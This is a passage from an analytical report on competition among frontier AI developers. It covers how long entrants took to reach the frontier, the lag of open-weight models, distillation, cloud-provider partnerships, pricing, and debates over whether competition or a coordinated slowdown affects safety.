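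Amazon took the longest, 44 months from announcing its Titan models in April 2023 to releasing Ergo in December 2026. Ergo is the best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure, but it was 175 days behind the proprietary frontier on release. Amazon had its own chips, cloud and capital throughout. If an entrant needed only these, Amazon should have arrived years earlier.

### Working with less compute

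DeepSeek was founded in July 2023 and released its reasoning model R1 18 months later, in January 2025. According to Raschka, R1 came 130 days after the first proprietary model with an equal score. DeepSeek's start was unusual because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already bought thousands of GPUs and hired people who could use them.

DeepSeek has stayed close to the leading developers without catching them. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models, puts DeepSeek's later V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the leaders, the smallest gap in the paper.

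Moonshot, another Chinese developer, was founded in March 2023 and released Kimi K3 in July 2026. That model was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, and four months later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. This is good evidence that a company can follow the frontier closely with less compute than the leaders, but Moonshot took 40 months to reach that position.

### Renting the capacity

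Mistral, a French start-up founded in April 2023, trained its early models on rented and public machines. Ten months after its founding, it released Mistral Large, which it ranked second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. Leading developers then moved further ahead. SemiAnalysis describes the same pattern after Mistral's Mixtral model, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

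Inflection AI, an American start-up, said in March 2024, about two years after its founding, that its newest model approached GPT-4's performance with 40 percent of the training compute. Later that month Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models.

Anthropic is the main exception. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in early 2021, and in March 2024, about 38 months later, its Claude 3 Opus took first place in Chatbot Arena. It is one of the three leading developers and still rents nearly all its compute. A developer can therefore succeed while renting, though Anthropic had founders who had worked on GPT-3 and billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

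| Developer | Start | Came near the frontier | Months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | February 2025, first in Chatbot Arena | 19 | Led another index in July 2025, behind by late 2026 |
| Meta | February 2023 | July 2024, 71 days behind | 17 | Lost ground with Llama 4 |
| Microsoft | March 2024 | Not by August 2025, when it was 13th in Chatbot Arena | – | Not among the three leaders |
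| Amazon | April 2023 | December 2026, 175 days behind | 44 | Too early to tell |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | January 2025, 130 days behind | 18 | Still a follower |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | July 2026, 95 days behind | 40 | 64 days behind in November 2026 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | February 2024, second on the company's own comparison | 10 | Fell behind |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | March 2024, first in Chatbot Arena | About 38 | One of the leaders |

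The starting dates are not fully comparable, because Meta had done AI research for a decade before its first Llama model, and a company's public launch can come months after its founders begin work. The table also consists mostly of companies that had some success, so it makes entry look easier than it is. Entry has also become more expensive. The $6 billion xAI raised in May 2024 would cover less than two thirds of the $9.6 billion compute budget estimated above.

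### The lag of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. These models are convenient evidence about followers because outsiders can test them freely and most of the strongest come from companies outside the leading three.

Raschka measures the lag as the number of days from when a proprietary model first reached a given score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to when an open-weight model with an equal score was released. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag by Raschka's measure was 64 days. A lag counted to the current date grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model.

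Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Proprietary models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months.

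Mozilla's fit also gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but it would be unwise to rely on such a long extrapolation from few models.

Open models appear to lag further on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new work. But the private tests cover fewer tasks, and a developer whose customers need only the tasks that open models do well may see no lag.

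Estimates of past lags differ even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek's V3 with a proprietary model, Claude 3 Opus, and puts the lag at 9.8 months. SemiAnalysis matches V3 with GPT-4o, which gives about seven months. Because the choice of comparison model can change the estimate this much, differences of two or three months between studies mean little.

All these figures count from the day the leaders released a model. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case followers are further behind than these figures suggest. But customers can buy only released models, so the public lag is the one that matters to them.

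A model's lag behind the frontier does not measure how long a newcomer would need to enter, because it leaves out the developer's years before the model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind the frontier but came out 44 months after its developer was founded.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can save time by training on the outputs of the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. It sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. On reasoning problems, the answers can include worked solutions, so the follower gets good examples without paying experts to write them or finding them by trial and error.

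DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and it solved 47 percent of problems from a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions from its own R1 model.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its rivals as copiers, and nobody outside those companies can say how many months the exchanges saved them. Sixteen million exchanges would be a tiny part of the text used in pretraining, but they could supply a great deal of later training.

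A company that relies on distillation has to wait for a leading developer's model to copy. Leaders can delay such followers by keeping their best models private, watching for suspicious accounts or hiding the reasoning behind an answer. Distillation therefore helps a company stay close behind the leaders much more than it helps it overtake them.

A newcomer can also start from a follower's published weights and do only the later training. This would save the cost of pretraining, but the newcomer's progress would depend on Moonshot or another company continuing to publish models.

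### A moving target

Epoch AI equates a four-month lag with eight index points, or about two points a month. At that pace, a newcomer that took 13 months to match today's best model would still be about 26 points behind the leaders.

The time a follower needs to catch up is its gap with the leaders divided by the difference between their monthly rates of improvement. If the follower is eight points behind and improves by 2.5 points a month while the leaders improve by two, it needs 8/(2.5 − 2), or 16 months. If the leaders speed up to three points a month, the follower never catches up.

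There is fairly good evidence that at least one leading developer has sped up. Staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

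*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Whether this leaves newcomers further behind depends on how much of the same help they can get. An entrant can rent Claude or GPT models to write its code and run its experiments, so it gets some of the acceleration. But the leaders use their newest models before anyone else can, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include these unreleased models. The leaders also protect what they learn. According to METR's *Independent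 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, offers a less worrying explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company may have had a single speed-up from the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic simply later. On this account a method that one company developed eventually reached another, and a newcomer could adopt it from the start.

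OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express loss, fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

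Usefulness does not change sevenfold when loss does. The same break does not appear in indexes of model capabilities, and METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan observes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

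gw thinks the break may be a one-time recovery. OpenAI had trouble enlarging its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the target jumped in 2026 but will not keep moving at the new speed. Less than a year of data cannot rule this out, and an investor deciding whether to fund a newcomer would want to know the answer.

The leaders might also slow down on purpose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was interested in shared measures of this kind. Such limits would give an entrant time to catch up in pretraining, but the leaders' models would still improve through later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight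 models improve*, finds that open reasoning models with the same loss still improve about 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall.

### A fast case and a slow case

In the fast case, an experienced team with investors already interested rents a complete cluster of modern GPUs, perhaps one that another developer has given up, and nothing serious goes wrong. In the slow case, a new company has to raise money, build a site and wait for power, and its first pretraining run fails after three months. The figures below are in months from the decision to begin.

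| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0–2 | 0–6 |
| Data and staff | 0–5 | 3–15 |
| Chips | 2–4, rented with the site | 6–24, arriving as the site is ready |
| Site and power | 2–4, rented | 6–24 |
| Cluster start-up | 4–5 | 24–27 |
| Experiments | 2–7, first on a small cluster | 9–30, the last three on the full cluster |
| Pretraining | 7–10 | 30–37, including the failed run |
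| Later training | 10–12 | 37–41 |
| Testing and release | 12–13 | 41–43 |

In the fast case, finance, experiments and the three training and testing steps determine the total time of 13 months (2 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 1). The cluster is ready in month 5, so getting it sooner would not help. In the slow case, the site and its power supply determine the timing, and the total is 43 months (6 + 18 + 3 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 2). Better staff would shorten the last part but could not speed up the grid connection.

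Every company in the table above took longer than thirteen months except Mistral, which did not match the best model of its day. A rival could now do it in thirteen months because more of the methods are public and AI can do more of the work, but that schedule leaves no time for mistakes. Forty-three months is close to what Moonshot and Amazon took, for different reasons.

A cloud company with its own cluster could skip the two months for arranging finance and finish in 11 months, though the histories of Amazon and Microsoft give reason to doubt that estimate. A newcomer that started from published weights might need eight months: two for finance, two for experiments, three for later training and one for testing. However, it would be improving another company's model.

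The leaders would keep improving while a rival prepared, which makes both cases harder. At two index points a month, they would gain 26 points before the fast entrant finished and 86 before the slow one did. To finish only eight points behind the leaders, as today's open models are, the fast entrant would have to build a model 18 points better than today's best. The slow entrant's model would have to be 78 points better, and planning that far ahead is close to guesswork.

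Neither case meets the tests for supply-side substitution. Thirteen months is too long under the European comparison, because a business that uses AI models through a programming interface can usually test and adopt another in weeks or months. The American agencies set no fixed period for a rapid entrant, though their 1992 guidelines used one year for a similar category. Even an entrant that met that limit would fail on sunk costs, because a company cannot recover the $2.4 billion it spends on a training run if the model turns out to be poor.

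Potential competition has a looser time limit. The Commission's 2004 merger guidelines normally treat entry as timely if it happens within two years. Only the fast case meets that limit. For American officials reviewing a merger, even a year of higher prices or weaker models might be too long.

Moonshot, SpaceX, Meta and Amazon already sell models or give them away, so an analyst does not need to predict their entry. If customers would switch to those models when a leader raised its price, the models are already in the market through demand substitution, and the companies' next training runs are expansion by existing competitors.

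## Whether the threat of a rival restrains the leading developers

A newcomer would need at least a year to train a frontier model, but the leading developers might behave differently today if they expected one to try. In the early 1980s, the economist William Baumol and his colleagues argued that even a monopolist has to charge a competitive price in a "contestable" market. A newcomer can enter such a market freely, leave it without losing money, and win customers before the incumbent changes its prices. Airline routes were a common example, because a carrier can fly its planes elsewhere if a route does poorly.

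AI models fall far short of the timing condition, because a developer can change its prices in a day. It can charge high prices now and cut them when a rival arrives. Producing a better model takes longer, so if the prospect of entry restrains the leaders, the effect should appear more in their research and compute purchases than in their prices.

### What cloud owners would gain by helping a newcomer

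The companies with the most computing capacity to offer a newcomer have a financial interest in the leading developers. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, draws on the companies' internal documents up to September 2024. The table compares the report's figures with terms that Microsoft and Anthropic have since disclosed.

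| Partnership | Terms in the FTC staff report | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested; "billions" in cloud spending; Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider | Sales through any cloud; non-exclusive licence for Microsoft until 2032; capped revenue share to Microsoft until 2030 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion invested, for non-voting shares; at least $4 billion in cloud spending | At least $110.0 billion in cloud spending |
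| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested, for non-voting shares; at least $3 billion in cloud spending | At least $121.3 billion in cloud spending |

The cloud companies also obtained less visible advantages. At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) dissents from part of the report.

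The exclusive arrangements have loosened since then. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. This removed a legal obstacle to OpenAI's deal with Amazon, worth up to $50 billion, according to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon now do business with both developers, so each has less reason to favour either developer. They may also have more reason to protect both from an outsider.

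A cloud company that owns part of a leading developer is more likely to turn a newcomer away if another customer wants the same machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that it owns 20 percent of the developer and could earn $1 billion by renting a cluster to the newcomer. If the newcomer succeeds, the developer loses $3 billion in profit, and the cloud company's share of that loss is $600 million. If the cluster would otherwise stand empty, the company should rent it out, because the $1 billion exceeds its share of the loss. But if another customer would pay $950 million, refusing the newcomer costs only $50 million, which is worthwhile if refusal has more than a one-in-twelve chance of keeping the newcomer out.

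A cloud provider therefore loses little by withholding capacity during a shortage, and the shortage lasted for most of 2026. One refusal is unlikely to stop a newcomer if several other clouds have suitable clusters available, but it is much more likely to if they have sold theirs. Google has a stronger motive to refuse than the investor in the example, because it would bear the whole loss if a newcomer took customers from Gemini.

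*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, formerly the top antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through prices or access to compute. The FTC's documents do not establish that anyone refused a newcomer for this reason. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups because they needed short bursts of GPU time and could not commit to long contracts. Another complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding GPUs. In those conditions, a start-up would have had trouble renting a cluster even from a company with no investment to protect.

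The partnerships may also have discouraged the cloud companies from competing with the developers. Executives at one cloud company agreed that "double-spending" on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a developer. Another company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Microsoft's new terms with OpenAI probably weaken its incentive to train a substitute for OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling those models through its cloud, and now pays nothing.

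Nvidia has a better reason to help newcomers, because more developers mean more buyers for its chips. Its planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, could help newcomers reach customers. But Bologa reports that the Department of Justice is asking whether the deal would tie those developers to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it has a stake in which developers win.

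### Prices and margins

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen rapidly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions had been falling by a factor of 40 each year. On other tests, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900.

Falling costs alone could produce these figures, which are often cited as proof of competition. Suppose a monopolist charges $100 for something that costs it $30. If better chips and smaller models cut the cost to $3 and it keeps the same 70 percent margin, its price falls to $10. Customers pay 90 percent less, but the monopolist has as much market power as before. The figures also describe capabilities that many companies can now supply, so they are weak evidence of what a leader can charge for its newest model.

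Prices for the best models have fallen less steadily. Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and charged the same for each new Opus model for 20 months. In November 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of those prices, six days after Google released Gemini 3. The timing suggests pressure from an existing rival, though Anthropic's costs may also have fallen. When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025, it said it had made the same model cheaper to run.

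A developer can sometimes raise prices too. In November 2024 Anthropic charged four times as much for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as for its predecessor, and said the new price reflected the model's greater intelligence. OpenAI and Google sold cheaper small models at the time. Customers could keep using the old Haiku, so the increase was partly a higher price for a better product.

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the clearest recent view of a leading developer's finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to a revaluation of notes as the company's own value rose. Parekh notes that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its compute costs. These figures alone are weak evidence of whether rivals restrain the company. A developer can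 lose money because rivals hold its prices down or because it is spending heavily on its next model, and it can make money in a competitive market when everyone is short of capacity.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its compute for years, while its customers can leave at any time. This exposes Anthropic to competition, but it might also discourage a newcomer. Suppose the compute for one unit of service costs $60 and everything else costs $5. A developer that has to pay for the compute anyway would accept any price above $5 rather than leave it idle. A newcomer that has not yet rented any compute needs to expect a price of at least $65 to enter.

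The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that an incumbent can deter entry by sinking money into capacity in advance. Anthropic probably signed its compute contracts because it was short of compute, but they could also deter entry. The threat of a price war is weaker during a shortage, because the incumbent has no idle capacity to fill by cutting prices.

### Releases and customers who switch

The leading developers respond to models that are already on sale. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to postpone other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. Google already had its own chips, models and customers, so OpenAI was responding to an existing rival.

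DeepSeek's R1 is a better case for studying entry. After its release in January 2025, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini would be out in about two weeks, so o3-mini probably wasn't a response to R1. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model the previous November. If fear of DeepSeek's entry had been driving OpenAI, OpenAI might have visibly reacted then.

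According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. Companies tend to overstate risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over any they omit, but this is still fairly good evidence that competition affects Anthropic's choice of research. The statement does not distinguish OpenAI and Google from companies that have yet to train a frontier model.

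In a July 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11 percent of companies had switched supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent, and Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 32 percent.

These findings can be consistent if the market is growing fast. If OpenAI has 50 of 100 units of business, keeps all of them, and wins 25 of the next 200, its share falls from 50 to 25 percent. Established customers may therefore be fairly loyal while new spending remains open to whoever has the best model. By October 2026 Parekh thought Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, at least for now.

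Cloud platforms make switching easier by offering several developers' models through one service. Since April, OpenAI has been free to offer its products on Amazon's platform, where customers can already buy Claude. This should increase rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. A newcomer would also benefit, but only if Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered its model on their platforms.

### Whether competition makes developers safer

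Competition can reward careful developers. A bank that buys an AI model wants one that keeps clients' data private and does not invent figures. If the model fails, the bank can switch to a competitor, and a developer with a reputation for reliability can charge more. When there are several independent developers, a serious fault in one company's model also does not affect everyone.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, defended competition in September 2026, according to the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. She gave the speech at Fordham's annual conference in New York on September 17. In an extract published by the European Commission, she called antitrust enforcement the first line of defence in keeping markets open. She added that enforcement could come too late in digital markets, which also need rules set in advance, and that a main aim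 had been to stop large technology companies from carrying their past dominance into AI.

Ribera did not present competition as sufficient. Three days earlier in Spain, she had called AI companies' own warnings "absolutely worrying" and asked for mechanisms to deal with such concentrated economic power (Vélez, *Teresa Ribera considera “absolutamente preocupantes” los avisos de los gigantes*, 2026). She also argued that regulation would help officials find problems quickly (laSexta, *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*, 2026).

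The opposing argument is that competition encourages developers to rush. A developer that delays a model for two months of extra tests may lose customers to one that does not. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions. The danger can increase when there are more teams, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and when teams know more about each other's progress. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, which exaggerates the pressure in a market where developers release new models every few months.

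Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers can see the precaution and would be harmed without it. The bank will notice invented figures. It can't easily tell whether the developer spent three weeks or three months testing whether the model would help someone attack a power grid, and most victims of such an attack would not be the developer's customers. Competition should therefore improve reliability more consistently than protection against rare disasters. The size of a developer's lead also matters, because a company six months ahead can test for two months and still release first.

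Some leaders have described this pressure themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down and the government to waive antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Constantin reported the same day that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators (2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own, but Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

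Many people distrust the request. Mistral and others accuse their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Law360 reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*) and that the Trump administration described their campaign as "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

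Other views are more sympathetic. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the European Commission's president wanted slower development. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp asks why so many industries have bodies that set safety standards in advance if punishing harm afterwards is enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety.

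A joint slowdown would resemble the hypothetical monopolist test, with slower improvement in place of a higher price. Suppose the leaders stopped releasing better models for six months. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so if their developers kept up their pace, these models would catch up after about four months and be ahead for the last two. Leaders who feared this would want the limits to cover everyone, as Amodei does. But limits on everyone would also suit leaders who simply wanted to stay ahead. Mistral would gain time from a pause that bound only its American rivals, so its objection makes most sense if it expects to be bound too.

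### Who would enter, and who would rather be a supplier

The most credible entrants are companies that already have most of what they need to compete. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. One cloud company in the FTC study expected little loss if its partner defaulted, because it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally. Each of these companies has a reason to compete if a developer's terms become too expensive, so the developer has an incentive to keep them satisfied.

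A lack of money need not stop an independent team either. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The compute budget estimated earlier for an entrant, $9.6 billion, is less than 7 percent of that. Anthropic and xAI both reached the frontier as start-ups. With so much revenue available, investors could reasonably fund another attempt by experienced researchers, and the leaders would be unwise to assume that nobody will make one.

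On the other side, most owners of adaptable capacity have chosen to supply the leaders. SpaceX and TeraWulf rent sites to Anthropic, even though SpaceX has a competing model. Microsoft sells compute to Anthropic, and Amazon has a deal with OpenAI. These companies could enter, but supplying is safer because a supplier earns rent whether or not its tenant's next model succeeds, while an entrant loses the cost of a failed training run.

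An entrant also has to expect the leaders to react. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and could respond with lower prices, a model it had held back, or better offers to the entrant's researchers. The prices an entrant sees before it starts may therefore be much higher than those it will face a year later. That makes entry less attractive and gives the leaders little reason to hold prices down before anyone enters.

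The second case is stronger for prices. For the pace of research, the evidence doesn't show which case is stronger, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already give one another strong reasons to hurry. The companies that might switch capacity could disappear without any obvious effect on that pace. They would matter more if the three developers merged, agreed to slow down, or if one of them took a clear lead.

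### Evidence that would separate threatened from actual rivalry

A 2008 airline study by Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson is a good model for the missing evidence. They looked at routes where the low-cost carrier Southwest had begun serving the airports at both ends but did not yet fly between them. Southwest was then much more likely to start flying the route, and established airlines cut their fares. More than half of Southwest's total effect on those fares came before its first flight on the route.

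The equivalent for AI would be a leader that improved its terms after a credible newcomer secured a large cluster but before the newcomer released a model. OpenAI's price cut for GPT-4o is a weak example. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that xAI had begun training at Memphis, and two weeks later OpenAI halved the model's input price and cut its output price by a third. But Meta had just released Llama 3.1 405B, and Google cut the price of a smaller Gemini model by more than 70 percent that month. Competition from models already on the market explains OpenAI's decision at least as well as the threat from xAI does.

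A careful study would compare the terms a leader offers to customers the newcomer could serve with those it offers to customers the newcomer could not. If the newcomer were Chinese, a leader might offer better terms to private companies but not to US government agencies that would never buy from the newcomer. Internal pricing documents that named the newcomer would be stronger evidence, and the FTC has the power to demand them. Contract length also matters, because a leader that offers a discount in return for a three-year commitment may be responding to a threat, but the commitment also makes those customers harder for the newcomer to win.

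A clearer test may come in 2027, when SpaceX will be able to end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX took back several hundred thousand GPUs to train Grok, the move would be public months before a stronger model appeared. Anthropic might then raise its prices simply because it had lost compute, but OpenAI and Google would have lost none. If they offered better terms during those months, with no new model on the market to explain the change, that would suggest that capacity can restrain the leaders before anyone has finished training a model on it.
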